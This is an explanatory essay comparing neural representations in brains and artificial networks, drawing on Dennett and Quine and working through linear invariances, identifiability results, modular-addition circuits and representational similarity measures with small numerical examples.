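# Same knowledge, different neural codes: what brains and neural networks share when their representations differ

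## The question, and the analogy of one manual in several languages

A neural representation is a state of a brain or artificial neural network that stands for something, such as a face, a place, a word or the position of a limb. Neuroscientists compare these states across people and animals, and AI researchers compare them across trained models. Two people who know the same things, or two networks that give the same answers, can have quite different internal activity, so in both fields it is unclear what, if anything, they share beyond their outward performance.

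Suppose a manufacturer prints the repair manual for a water pump in English and in Chinese. Apart from the part numbers, the two versions share no characters, and a dot-by-dot comparison of their pages would find almost no similarity. Yet a mechanic in Leeds and a mechanic in Chengdu, each following their own copy, loosen the same bolts in the same order and replace the same seal, because both versions give the same instructions about the same machine. Whether two brains or two networks are ever related in this way depends partly on experimental results and partly on what "the same" should mean.

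### Neurons, units and activation patterns

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses to other cells. How fast it fires depends on the pulses that reach it and on the strength of each incoming connection. An artificial neural network is a computer program that loosely imitates this. Its "units" are numbers. The program calculates a unit's value by multiplying each input by a weight (the strength of that connection), adding up the products, and applying a simple function to the sum, such as one that turns negative sums into zero. Units are arranged in layers. The first layer takes in the raw input, such as the brightness of each dot in a photograph. Later layers work on the results of earlier ones, and the last layer gives the answer. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time until the answers are mostly right. Usually nobody chooses what a unit in the middle layers should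 respond to.

Researchers show a brain or a network one picture and record how strongly each neuron or unit responds. The resulting list of numbers is called the activation pattern. With two units, the pattern is a point on a graph with two axes. With a thousand units, the graph has a thousand axes, but the distance between two points is calculated the same way.

A population code is the usual alternative to having one neuron per concept. In such a code, the joint pattern over many neurons carries the information, and each neuron takes part in many patterns. The philosopher Dennett (1981), in *Brainstorms*, gave a reason to doubt that a concept depends on one neuron. If a single "grandmother neuron" stood for someone's grandmother, the death of that cell would leave the person unable to recognise her or even to think about her. Neurons die all the time, and nothing like this happens. This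 is an argument against sole reliance on one cell, but it doesn't rule out cells that respond very selectively.

Dennett also gave the example of a row of nine light bulbs, which serves as a population code small enough to inspect. Each bulb is on or off, so the row has 2⁹ = 512 patterns, enough for the numbers from 0 to 511. Binary notation is one way to assign patterns to numbers, but a random assignment carries the information just as well for anyone who has the full list. An outsider who has only part of the list can work out the binary rule and predict the remaining entries, but can't do this with a random assignment because it has no rule.

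The two assignments also differ in how far apart they place the patterns for different numbers. The distance between two patterns is the number of bulbs in which they differ. In binary, 0 and 1 are one bulb apart, and 0 and 511 are nine apart. Rearranging the bulbs along the row changes which bulb represents which binary digit but preserves all these distances. Randomly reassigning patterns to numbers scrambles the distances. The arrangement these distances describe is called representational geometry, and much of the research on shared representations is about whether two systems differ by something like a rearrangement of the bulbs or something like a random reassignment.

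### Vehicle, code, content and world

The manual also helps separate a representation's vehicle from its content, which the word "representation" runs together. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* defines a vehicle as the physical state or structure that carries content. A state has content if it represents things as being a certain way, and so has a condition under which it is accurate. If a representation plays a causal role in a process, it does so through its vehicle. In the manual, the ink rather than the meaning of the sentence reflects light into the mechanic's eye.

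| In the workshop | Term | In a brain or a network |
|---|---|---|
| The marks on the page | Vehicle | The activation pattern at a given moment |
| English or Chinese | Code | The rule by which this particular system assigns patterns to things |
| The instructions | Content | What the pattern is about, and how it represents that thing as being |
| The pump | World | The face, place or object itself |
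| The mechanic | Later processing | The neurons or layers that take up the pattern and turn it into an action or an answer |

The mechanic is the easiest part of the analogy to forget. Dennett mentions that activity in a locust's nervous system carries accurate information about the position of its wings. When experimenters blocked this input and substituted random input, the locust kept its flying rhythm and ability. A scientist could read wing position off the signal, but the insect apparently made no use of it. After finding that a pattern carries information, researchers therefore still have to find what in the system uses the pattern, and for what.

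### Five senses of "the same knowledge"

Dennett argues that a grandfather clock, a digital wristwatch and a sundial share no physical feature worth naming when they all register 10:00 a.m. In his view, clocks have a function in common, whatever their materials or design. The grandfather clock and the wristwatch are also enough to distinguish five things people may mean when they say that two systems know the same thing.

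The owner of the clock and the owner of the watch both answer "ten o'clock" and both catch the 10:20 train. This is sameness of behaviour, and it can hold even when one device carries more information than the other. If the watch has a 24-hour display, it distinguishes ten in the morning from ten at night. The clock's dial looks the same at both times, so its owner glances at the window to tell which it is. Decodable information is the information that an outside procedure can recover from a system's activation patterns. As the locust shows, the system does not necessarily use it.

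Suppose a clockmaker adds a small disc for morning and night, so that the dial and the display carry the same information to the minute. Their geometry still differs. From 09:59 to 10:00 the minute hand moves six degrees, as it does every minute, while all four digits change on the display. A minute later only one digit changes. Neighbouring times always look alike on the dial but sometimes look very different on the display. Two brains or networks share a geometry when things that are close together in one are also close together in the other, and likewise for things that are far apart. Researchers score this in several ways, which vary in the differences they ignore.

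Two systems can share a geometry and still compute their results differently, just as two clocks can have identical dials when one keeps time with a pendulum and the other with a quartz crystal. Sharing a step-by-step computation requires much more than a match at one stage, because the two systems must pass through corresponding intermediate states, each leading to the next in a corresponding way.

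Internal similarity, however complete, also does not obviously guarantee that two systems refer to the same objects. Suppose two watches come from the same production line, and someone sets one to London time and the other to Tokyo time. Each will show 10:00 at some point in the day, with the same display, geometry and mechanism, but one reading is about the hour in London and the other about the hour in Tokyo. The difference depends on facts outside the watches, namely how somebody set them and what they use them for. Philosophers dispute what plays this role for brains and networks.

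These senses can't be ranked so that each includes the ones below it. The two watches share a computation but differ in reference, while the clock and the watch share a reference but differ in computation. The claim that two systems "share a representation" therefore means little unless it specifies the sense, and evidence for it in one sense may not be evidence for it in another.

### Quine's bushes and Dennett's brain writing

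Philosophers had described outward agreement despite inward differences well before anyone could compare artificial networks at scale. In *Word and Object*, Quine (1960) likened people who grow up speaking the same language to bushes trimmed into the shape of identical elephants. The bushes have the same outline, but their twigs and branches fill it in differently.

Quine's example is the word "red". Society teaches it by rewarding a speaker who says "red" while looking at something red, and by penalising the word otherwise. A man with normal colour vision learns to tie the word to the effect of red light on his retina. A man with red-green colour blindness gets the same training and ends up using the word in nearly the same way, but he does so by responding to light of various wavelengths in combination with brightness, saturation, shape and setting. He learns to call sunsets and boiled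 lobsters red, but not grass or live lobsters. Quine writes that "a chaotic personal diversity of connections" lies beneath the uniformity that makes communication possible.

Society can correct only what it can observe, so its corrections make people's outward behaviour more alike but put no direct pressure on the mechanism inside. Much the same holds for a network whose training scores only its answers. But Quine's men match only roughly, and an optician could tell them apart in seconds with a card of coloured dots, so "same behaviour" always means the same over some range of tests. The bushes also show only that the inside *may* vary. A sufficiently detailed elephant shape might leave few ways for the branches to grow. Quine had no recordings that bore on this, and the image cannot settle it.

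Dennett (1975), in *Brain Writing and Mind Reading*, asked whether a neuroscientist could discover a belief that a person's behavior doesn't reveal. His example is Sam, an art critic who praises and promotes his son's mediocre paintings. Either Sam thinks they are bad and lies out of love, or love has blinded him and he thinks they are good, and nothing he will ever say or do settles which. The neuroscientist would match Sam's brain states to the beliefs he openly holds, work out the system, and use it to read the belief he keeps hidden. This would require what Dennett calls brain writing: stored tokens, rather like sentences, with a grammar that lets an investigator who knows part of the system read the rest. The brain would also need a mechanism that reads the tokens and connects them to action.

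Dennett finds the idea tempting and suspects that it is incoherent, though he admits he has no proof. One difficulty is that a person has endlessly many beliefs, such as that salt is not sugar, that tweed coats are not made of salt, and that a grain of salt is smaller than an elephant. No brain has room to list them all, so it must store a core and deduce the rest as needed. But the mechanism that does the deducing needs information about what to retrieve and what follows from what. If that information is also stored in sentences, a second mechanism is needed to consult them, and so on in an infinite regress. So the brain must store at least some of its knowledge in a form other than sentences. This is a strong argument against a brain that stores *only* sentences, but it does not apply to graded patterns over many neurons, which do not need that kind of grammar.

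The essay considers one person's brain at a time, but in the introduction to the later collection Dennett asks what two people have in common when both believe that snow is white. He rejects the same physical brain state as hopelessly strong. He also rejects the same program at the same point in its run, because people differ so much in nature and upbringing that there is no more reason to expect a common program than a common chemistry. His own answer is that one can predict the behaviour of both people by attributing that belief to them. This answer places what they share close to the level of behaviour, but their brains could have more in common. Two brains could run different programs and still place colours, faces or animals in the same positions relative to one another, which would be a weaker similarity than a shared program but a stronger one than Dennett's answer requires.

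### Where the analogy may break

A bilingual mechanic can compare copies of a manual in two languages and say whether page 40 means the same in each. Nobody can read two brains this way. A researcher has to build the dictionary, usually by presenting the same pictures or sentences to both systems and pairing up the resulting patterns. If two dictionaries fit equally well, there is no native speaker to ask. Dennett thought that in some such cases, where the rival translations predict the same behaviour, there is no fact about which one gets the content right.

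A language is also a public convention. "Bolt" keeps its meaning because English speakers keep using it that way and correct those who don't. No community enforces a neuron's meaning, and the social pressure that Quine describes acts on words. Many manuals are written in Chinese, but a neural code may have only one user. If so, two brains would be less like books in two languages than like two notebooks in private shorthand. Using the analogy means assuming that neural codes are shared, as languages are, and experiments have to test that assumption.

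The manual is also separate from the mechanic, who can lend it to a colleague. In a neural network, the weights that store the results of training also do the processing, so there is no separate manual to lend. In a 1978 postscript, Dennett pointed to the trade-off between storing information in coded form and storing it "tacitly", in the organisation of the system. If much of what a brain knows is tacit in this sense, comparing activation patterns will miss some of it.

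Finally, a manual can be wrong, as when it gives the wrong direction for turning a bolt. Many scientists who speak of neural representation seem reluctant to say that brain activity can be wrong. In *What do neuroscientists mean when they use the term 'representation'?* (Middlebrooks, 2025), the philosophers Luis Favela and Edouard Machery describe their survey of about 800 neuroscientists, psychologists and philosophers. Respondents hedged over whether activity in the described experiments "represented" the stimulus, and the neuroscientists among them were very unwilling to call any activity a misrepresentation. Machery contrasts smoke, which indicates fire but cannot misrepresent it, with a map, which can get a city wrong. Rosa Cao, another philosopher in the discussion, does not accept the survey's conclusion, because researchers may use the word confidently in ways its questions did not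 cover. The distinction still matters for the analogy. If a pattern of activity is only a sign, as smoke is, then two brains can carry the same information about a face without either containing anything like an instruction that a translator could get right or wrong.

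## How the same behaviour can rest on different internal codes

Quine's bushes share an outline, but his image doesn't specify how much the twigs inside can differ. For small artificial networks, researchers can use algebra to calculate exactly how much the internal code can vary without changing the behaviour, and it can vary widely.

### Changing the code without changing the output

In a network with two layers of weights and no nonlinear function between them, each layer's weights form a matrix, or table of numbers. Each row of the first matrix, W1, holds the incoming weights of one hidden unit. Multiplying W1 by the list of inputs x gives the hidden activation pattern W1·x. The second matrix, W2, multiplies the hidden pattern in the same way to give the output W2·W1·x.

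If a matrix Q has an inverse Q⁻¹, which undoes whatever Q does, we can replace W1 with Q·W1 and W2 with W2·Q⁻¹. Each hidden pattern W1·x then becomes Q·W1·x. The output becomes W2·Q⁻¹·Q·W1·x, which equals the original W2·W1·x because Q⁻¹·Q cancels. This holds for every possible input, including untested ones.

Suppose W1 has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so the hidden units copy the two inputs. W2 has the rows (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the network outputs the sum and difference of the inputs. Let Q have the rows (2, 1) and (1, 1). Its inverse has the rows (1, −1) and (−1, 2). The new first matrix is Q itself, and the new second matrix, W2·Q⁻¹, has the rows (0, 1) and (2, −3). The input (1, 0) used to produce the hidden pattern (1, 0) and now produces (2, 1). The new readout turns this into 0·2 + 1·1 = 1 and 2·2 − 3·1 = 1, the same outputs as before. The last column of the table uses a different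 Q, with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which rotates every pattern by a quarter turn.

| Input | Output in all three networks | Original hidden pattern | After the mixing Q | After the quarter turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (0, 1) |
| B = (0, 1) | (1, −1) | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| C = (1, 1) | (2, 0) | (1, 1) | (3, 2) | (−1, 1) |

In the original network, A and B are the most distant pair, 1.41 apart, and C is at a distance of 1 from each. After the mixing, A and B are the closest pair, and B and C are 2.24 apart. A researcher who recorded only the hidden units would draw opposite conclusions about whether the two networks treat A and B as alike. The quarter turn also moves every pattern, but it preserves all the distances. Only rotations and reflections preserve the distance between every pair of patterns. For Q to do this, QᵀQ (Q with its rows and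 columns exchanged, times Q) must be the identity matrix, which leaves every pattern unchanged.

Most networks apply a nonlinear function between layers, commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which sets negative sums to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. With this step in place, mixing the sums generally changes the network's output, even if the new readout would otherwise undo the mixing. Suppose the sums arriving at the two hidden units are 3 and −1. The ReLU turns them into (3, 0), and the original readout gives (3, 3). If Q mixes the sums first, they become 5 and 2. Both are positive, so the ReLU leaves them unchanged, and the new readout gives (2, 4) because the −1 still affects the output instead of being set to zero.

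Two kinds of change to a layer of ReLU units always leave the network's output the same. One is reordering the units along with their weights, because the ReLU acts on each unit separately. The other is multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number, because the ReLU of twice a sum is twice the ReLU of the sum. A negative multiplier fails because it turns 3 into −3, which the ReLU sets to zero. If a group of units stays positive on every input, both before and after mixing, any invertible linear mixing of them also works, because the ReLU leaves their values unchanged and the next layer's weights can undo the mixing.

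Reordering units preserves distances, as with Dennett's light bulbs, but rescaling a unit stretches the space along one axis, so even here networks with the same outputs can have different geometries. Adding units can also change the hidden pattern without changing the output. In *Not all solutions are created equal*, Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) add units with arbitrary incoming weights and zero outgoing weights. They also duplicate a unit and halve the outgoing weights of both copies.

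### Which pressures fix the geometry

Many different hidden patterns can produce the same outputs, yet trained networks often arrive at patterns that reflect their task. To find out why, Braun and colleagues worked out every set of weights that gives a two-layer linear network the lowest possible error on its training data. These solutions extend beyond the family that Q generates, because inputs often vary in ways that don't matter for the task, and the hidden layer can carry this irrelevant variation as long as the readout cancels it. They then picked out the solutions that are also small in some respect, measuring size by the sum of the squared entries.

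| Solution type | What it keeps small, besides the error | Hidden geometry |
|---|---|---|
| General linear solution | Nothing | Free |
| Least-squares solution | The overall map W2·W1 | Free |
| Minimum representation-norm solution | Hidden activations and readout weights | Fixed, up to rotation or reflection |
| Minimum weight-norm solution | The weights of both layers | Fixed, up to rotation or reflection |

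Their test task was to link items to positions in a hierarchy. One of the general solutions they found solves the task even though its hidden patterns, plotted as points, form the shape of an elephant. When the activations and readout weights were small, the similarities between hidden patterns followed the hierarchy. When the weights in both layers were small, they reflected both the hierarchy and the similarities already present in the inputs. So two networks under different constraints can compute the same function with different geometries, even though each geometry is fixed.

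The sum-and-difference network gives some idea of why the size of the weights matters. Its squared weights add up to 6. They add up to 21 after the mixing Q, and to 6 again after the quarter turn. The original network reaches the lowest total for this task, about 5.66, if its hidden patterns grow by about a fifth and its readout weights shrink to match. Every other network with that total is a rotation or reflection of this rescaled network.

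Noise in the weights can have the same effect. An error in a readout weight changes the output in proportion to the hidden activation it multiplies, and an error in a first-layer weight changes it in proportion to the readout weights that pass it on. A network that must tolerate random errors in its weights therefore does best with small activations and small readout weights, and Braun and colleagues prove that only the minimum representation-norm solutions minimise the expected error. Noise in the input favours a small overall map but leaves the geometry free, because it passes through the product W2·W1, which is the same whatever Q is. Good performance on new data doesn't fix the geometry either, for the same reason. This may be their most surprising result, since one might expect a network that generalises well to need an orderly code.

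The mathematics covers only linear networks, so the researchers also tested a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units, trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Training from small weights produced hidden patterns grouped by digit. They then adjusted the network until its hidden activations for 1,024 training images, laid side by side, resembled a picture of two elephants, without changing the label it gave any training image. Keeping the labels is a weaker requirement than keeping the exact outputs, but even changes that preserved the outputs exactly could prevent a comparison of the patterns from revealing the task's structure. Noise in the weights harmed the padded networks more than the original, though the harm was smaller with duplicated units because the copies average out some of the noise.

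Training from small weights, or with a penalty on large ones, favours low-norm solutions, so networks in practice need not end up with arbitrary hidden codes like the elephants. Braun and colleagues show that the similarity between two hidden codes depends on such pressures as well as on the shared task. They also let a network's weights wander among equally good solutions. The network's behaviour never changed, but a linear decoder fitted to the hidden layer at the start soon failed. Neuroscientists observe something comparable in animals, whose neural responses can drift while their behaviour stays the same.

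### When the outputs do determine the code

In *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) ask what two models must share if their outputs agree exactly. Their theorem concerns the final stage of a large family of models, including many image classifiers and the language model GPT-2. Such a model turns an input x into a list f(x) of M numbers, its last hidden pattern. It also holds a list g(y) of M numbers for every possible answer y. The model scores an answer by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products, which is written f(x)·g(y). It then converts the scores into probabilities by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

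Suppose two models of this kind assign the same probabilities to every answer for every input. Then the ratio between the probabilities of "cat" and "dog" is also the same in both. The totals cancel in the ratio, and taking logarithms leaves

[g(cat) − g(dog)]·f(x) = [g′(cat) − g′(dog)]·f′(x),

where the primes mark the second model. This is one linear equation in the M unknown numbers of f(x). If there are M such pairs of answers, and no difference list among them is a combination of the others in either model, there are enough equations to solve for f(x). The solution is f(x) = A·f′(x), with the same invertible matrix A for every input. So the last hidden patterns of the two models are equal up to a linear map.

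The diversity condition on the pairs requires at least M + 1 possible answers. GPT-2 has more than enough, since it chooses among about 50,000 tokens (words and pieces of words), far more than the number of values in its last hidden pattern. The digit network with the elephants has far too few, with only ten answers for 1,024 hidden units. It also had to keep only its labels, not its probabilities. The elephants therefore don't contradict the theorem.

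The matrix A is the same as the earlier Q. Identifiability means that the outputs determine the representation up to some stated change, so the codes of two such models can differ only in the way shown in the sum-and-difference example. Any linear readout that works on one code has a counterpart on the other, but the distances can still differ. Two learned codes can also agree without either being a correct account of the world. *Cross-Entropy Is All You Need To Invert the Data Generating Process* (2024) separates the comparison of two learned representations from the harder question of whether a representation matches the hidden factors that produced the data.

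Exact agreement never happens in practice, so Roeder and colleagues measured how close trained models come. They used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the linear combinations of each model's units that correlate best with each other. An average correlation of 1 means that a linear map links the two codes. In a simulation that met all the conditions, the average rose to 1 during training. In image models it rose with more data and with larger networks. Across four sizes of GPT-2, the last layers matched much better than three earlier layers, as expected, since the theorem does not apply to earlier layers.

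Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, show that the theorem is fragile. They build two models whose answer lists all have the same length and point in different directions, with the hidden patterns for each answer clustered near its direction. In the second model they shuffle the directions among the answers and move each cluster to match, so cats might be next to dogs in one model and next to spaceships in the other. Both models still give the right answer the highest probability. As the answer lists grow longer, that probability approaches 1 and the models' outputs become almost identical. In one simulation, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001. The hidden patterns stayed where they were, and their average canonical correlation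 between the two models never rose above 0.001.

The proof by Roeder and colleagues uses the ratio between the probabilities of every pair of answers, however improbable. If one model gives "dog" a probability of one in a million for a photograph of a cat and another gives it one in a billion, the ratios involving "dog" differ a thousandfold. This difference barely changes the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which weights each answer by its probability. But the improbable answers determine the geometry of the representations, and tests that check only a model's top answer don't measure them.

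The evidence from trained networks is weaker than the mathematics. Nielsen and colleagues trained the same classifier twice on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, with only two numbers in the last hidden pattern. One run placed trucks between cars and ships, and the other placed them between cars and horses. The two runs had nearly the same test loss (1.19 and 1.18), and the canonical correlation between their codes was 0.55. But the divergence between their output probabilities was about 1.1, which is not close. The example therefore shows that networks with different codes can perform about equally well, but not that they can produce nearly the same outputs. Two dimensions also leave little room to put every class next to all the classes it resembles.

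Nielsen and colleagues recover a guarantee of similar representations by measuring the distance between outputs differently. Their distance is based on how differences in log-probability vary, so rare answers count, and when it is small enough, the representations must be similar. The CIFAR-10 models' outputs were too far apart for this guarantee to apply. On an artificial task, wider networks were more similar to one another in both outputs and representations, which agrees with the effect of size that Roeder and colleagues found.

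### Clock and pizza

The codes described so far differ in how they arrange their patterns, but two networks might also reach the same answer by different steps. The most closely studied possible example is modular addition, or clock arithmetic, where 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks to do this with 59 numbers instead of twelve. Both of their main networks learned to place the numbers around circles, but they seemed to use the circles differently.

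The "clock" procedure, which Nanda and colleagues had described earlier, adds angles. The network places a and b on the circle, uses trigonometric formulas to find the point at the sum of their angles, and scores each candidate answer c by how close it is to that point. If w is the angle between neighbouring numbers, the score is cos(w(a + b − c)). The formulas multiply one input's coordinates by the other's. A transformer can do this multiplication with attention, which lets one part of the input control how much weight another part gets.

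The "pizza" procedure averages the two points to get their midpoint, which lies inside the circle. On a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 3, 12 + 4 and 10 + 6 all equal 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line from 2 o'clock to 8 o'clock. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearer to that line than to any other fill two opposite slices of the pizza. The network only has to find which pair of slices contains the midpoint. This takes something like an absolute value, which is easy to build from ReLUs. Each answer's score is its clock score multiplied by |cos(w(a − b)/2)|, the midpoint's distance from the centre.

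This extra factor is a weakness. On the dial, 5 is opposite 11 and 1 is opposite 7, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though they add up to 4 and 8 on the dial. The network compensates by using several circles with the numbers in different orders, so that a pair that is opposite on one circle is closer together on another. Zhong and colleagues' pizza network had an accuracy of 32.8% when limited to one circle and 91.4% with three.

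The main test for telling the two procedures apart was whether the score of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. A measure called distance irrelevance is near 0 if the difference explains nearly all the variation in that score and near 1 if it explains almost none. It was 0.17 for a network with constant attention and 0.85 for one with ordinary attention. The pizza formula also explained about 99% of the variance in the constant-attention network's outputs, while the clock formula explained about 75%.

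Two later papers, by largely the same group of researchers, dispute that clock and pizza are different algorithms. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) compare both with the Chinese Remainder Theorem, a way of finding a number from its remainders. If a whole number below 91 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it can only be 10. In their account, each group of units with the same frequency (the same ordering of the numbers round a circle) narrows the answer to a set of neighbours on that circle. The overlap of several such sets leaves one candidate. Clock and pizza would then be two ways of carrying out one plan, just as two programs can search a maze in the same order but store their lists in different formats.

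One objection is that almost any two procedures count as the same if they are described abstractly enough. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, make a more concrete case for similarity. They took the networks that Zhong and colleagues had published and analysed the pre-ReLU activations of all the first-layer units that shared a frequency. In both the "clock" and the "pizza" network, two directions captured more than 99% of the variance, and the points formed the same filled disc. The units in both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together, a pattern that was supposed to distinguish the pizza network.

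The explanation starts from earlier findings that such a unit adds a wave that depends on a to one that depends on b. If the two waves are in step, the units together can only produce the disc. If the waves are out of step, they produce a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, which keeps the positions of a and b separate. Under these assumptions, a first layer of this kind never produces the clock's circle of summed angles. Across hundreds of trained networks, the waves were nearly in step in networks with either sort of attention. Networks that received the two inputs side by side, with no attention, formed the torus.

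This considerably weakens the 2023 claim as it applies to the first layer, but the differences in output that Zhong and colleagues measured remain, and researchers still use their test. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) reports distance irrelevance between 0.976 and 0.990 for every network it examined, which is clock-like. It also warns that explained variance alone can't separate the procedures, since the clock's formula accounts for 81% of the variance in artificial pizza outputs. A clock-like output is compatible with Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' account, because later layers can build a circle from a disc or a torus. Even by their account, the torus and the disc differ by more than a change of axes. A linear map can flatten the torus into the disc, but no linear map can reverse this, so no Q relates the two.

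### One skull, two networks

Modular addition has a known structure that a network can find. In *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025) raise the possibility that a network can give all the right answers without finding the structure of its task. Each of their networks draws a single picture. It takes the position of one dot as input and outputs the dot's colour, so running it on every position produces the whole picture, which shows the network's complete behaviour. Each hidden unit's activations across all positions can also be displayed as a picture, and these pictures show how the network builds up its output.

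Kumar and colleagues studied a network that draws a skull. It came from Picbreeder, a search with no fixed target in which networks grow more complex over generations. They converted it to ordinary layers without changing its computation, then trained other networks to draw the same skull by stochastic gradient descent, the standard training method. The output images match, but the patterns produced by the networks' internal units look very different. The evolved network comes close to what they call a unified factored representation, in which a single mechanism produces each regularity and different regularities have separate mechanisms. For instance, a single unit that computes a symmetric function of horizontal position can make everything built on it symmetric.

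They call the trained networks' internal code a fractured entangled representation. It is fractured because several disconnected mechanisms do what one could do, and entangled because features that should vary separately affect one another, as if changing the hair colour in a portrait also changed the trees behind it. When they varied the weights of the trained and evolved networks, they found it much easier to alter one feature of the picture at a time in the evolved ones. They suspect that fracture in large models harms generalisation, creativity and further learning.

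Besides being trained by a different method, the evolved network had no set target, and the search also chose its connections and each unit's function. Kumar and colleagues accept that gradient descent may not be the cause of the fracture, and suspect that any method aimed at one fixed goal tends to produce it. They also expect some readers to doubt that fracture matters. A single unit's picture depends on the choice of axes. Mixing the units of a tidy layer with some matrix Q would jumble every unit's picture, but a linear readout could still recover the tidy versions. Extending the findings from a network that draws one skull to a language model is an analogy, because the drawing network has no unseen inputs on which generalisation could fail.

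In the results of Roeder, Nielsen and their colleagues, larger networks had more similar representations. A defender of ordinary training could also cite this, but it doesn't show that the representations are well organised, because two networks could be fractured in the same way. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) sympathetically restates the hypothesis in a way that suggests a better test, which is to intervene on the representations. Two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. The skull networks fit this description, since they produce indistinguishable pictures but respond differently when someone changes their weights.

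### Equivalent grammars and a crab's stomach

Quine (1970), in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, asks what evidence could separate systems with the same output. He imagines two grammars of English, one in the old Latin style and the other by the linguist Otto Jespersen, that are extensionally equivalent, meaning they allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and they all end up sounding alike. In Quine's terms, both grammars fit every boy's speech because they describe it correctly, but each guides only the boys who learned from it, because a grammar must help cause behaviour to guide it.

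Quine was arguing against Noam Chomsky's view that native speakers unconsciously follow one grammar, so that one of two equivalent grammars can be right and the other wrong. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other into A and BC. Asking speakers which is correct won't help, because the investigator doesn't yet know what the question means. Quine would accept evidence from speakers' other dispositions, such as a readiness to make certain transformations or inferences and not others, but he complained that nobody had spelled out the criteria. Researchers who study neural networks are better placed than Quine's grammarian, because they can remove all but one of a network's circles and see whether it fails on opposite pairs, which is evidence about what guides its answers.

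Quine also considered a reply that resembles the argument from small weights. Any rival grammar that yields the same sentences might be hopelessly complicated, in which case all speakers must share the simple one. He answered that the linguist could then just choose the simplest grammar, and that the question of hidden rules has content only if different systems are comparably manageable. He added that his two real grammars disagree at some points. Nielsen and colleagues would look for small differences of this kind in the improbable answers.

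The best-known biological parallel is the small group of neurons that drives rhythmic movements in a crab's stomach. In a study cited by Braun and colleagues, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated such a circuit and found that very different strengths of its connections and membrane currents could produce nearly the same rhythm. A change in one part can compensate for a change in another, as Q⁻¹ compensates for Q. The simulations show that two crabs could keep the same rhythm with differently tuned circuits, but only measurements in the animals can establish how far they do.

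## What each comparison method counts as the same

Two networks can give identical outputs even though their hidden patterns differ by a reordering, a rotation or a stretch. Anyone comparing two codes must therefore decide which of these changes count as differences. Few people would count a reordering of the units, but rotations and stretches are harder to judge, and common methods differ in how they treat them.

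*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) lists more than thirty measures with their invariances, which are the changes to a code that don't affect the score. A measure that ignores more changes can tell fewer codes apart. The measures compare two tables, X and Y, which hold two systems' responses to the same stimuli, with one row per stimulus and one column per unit. The smallest group of changes contains only reorderings of the columns. Rotations and reflections include every reordering, and invertible linear maps include all of these as well as stretching and shearing. Affine maps, the largest group, add a constant shift to a linear map. Some measures also ignore multiplication of all responses by one positive number.

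Three small codes show what this means in practice. Each has two units and assigns patterns to a cup, a key and a shoe.

| Stimulus | Code A | Code B: A rotated by 90 degrees | Code C: A with its first axis stretched fourfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Key | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (12, 0) |
| Shoe | (0, 4) | (−4, 0) | (0, 4) |

### Matching units one to one

The strictest comparison requires every unit in one system to have its own counterpart in the other. Williams, Kornblith and colleagues (2021), in *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations*, write it as

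d(X, Y) = min ‖X − YΠ‖,

where Π is a reordering of the columns, the minimum runs over all reorderings, and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A standard algorithm finds the best pairing without trying them all. A distance of zero means that the two systems have the same units under different labels, which is about as close as two codes can come.

Codes A and B do badly on this test. Across the three stimuli, their first units correlate at +0.5 and their second units at −0.5. Pairing each code's first unit with the other's second gives +1 and −1, because B's second unit responds to the key exactly as A's first unit does, while B's first unit goes down by 4 for the shoe where A's second unit goes up by 4. The average correlation is zero under either pairing, even though B is only a rotated version of A.

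Code C shows that "one-to-one matching" is ambiguous. A and C are 9 apart by the formula above, because the key has moved from 3 to 12 on the first axis. A common alternative scores a pairing by the average correlation between matched units. A and C match perfectly by that method, because a correlation doesn't depend on how large a unit's responses are. The second method has some merit for ReLU networks, since rescaling a unit need not affect their outputs, and A and C could belong to two networks with identical behaviour. Code B couldn't be the output of a ReLU layer, since it contains a −4.

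Two systems rarely have the same number of units, so soft matching, which Khosla and Williams introduced, allows one unit to be divided among several counterparts in the other system. It chooses the match that makes the total mismatch between units as small as possible. When the systems have the same number of units, this reduces to an ordinary one-to-one pairing.

### Rotating one code onto the other

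Procrustes alignment replaces the reordering with a rotation or reflection Q:

d(X, Y) = min ‖XQ − Y‖ = √(‖X‖² + ‖Y‖² − 2‖XᵀY‖∗).

The last term is the sum of the singular values of XᵀY, the amounts by which that matrix stretches space along its main directions. The distance between A and B is zero. For A and C, XᵀY has 36 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so the distance is √(25 + 160 − 2·52) = 9. This equals the one-to-one distance because no rotation of A brings it closer to C.

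*Estimating Shape Distances on Neural Representations with Limited Samples* (2023) explains that this distance depends on the overall scale of the responses. Doubling every response in A produces a code at a distance of 5 from A. Researchers who don't want to count that as a difference instead use the angle between the two codes after the best rotation. They also usually centre the codes first by subtracting each unit's average response, so that a constant shift makes no difference. After centring, the angle between A and C is about 30 degrees, and the angle between A and a doubled A is zero.

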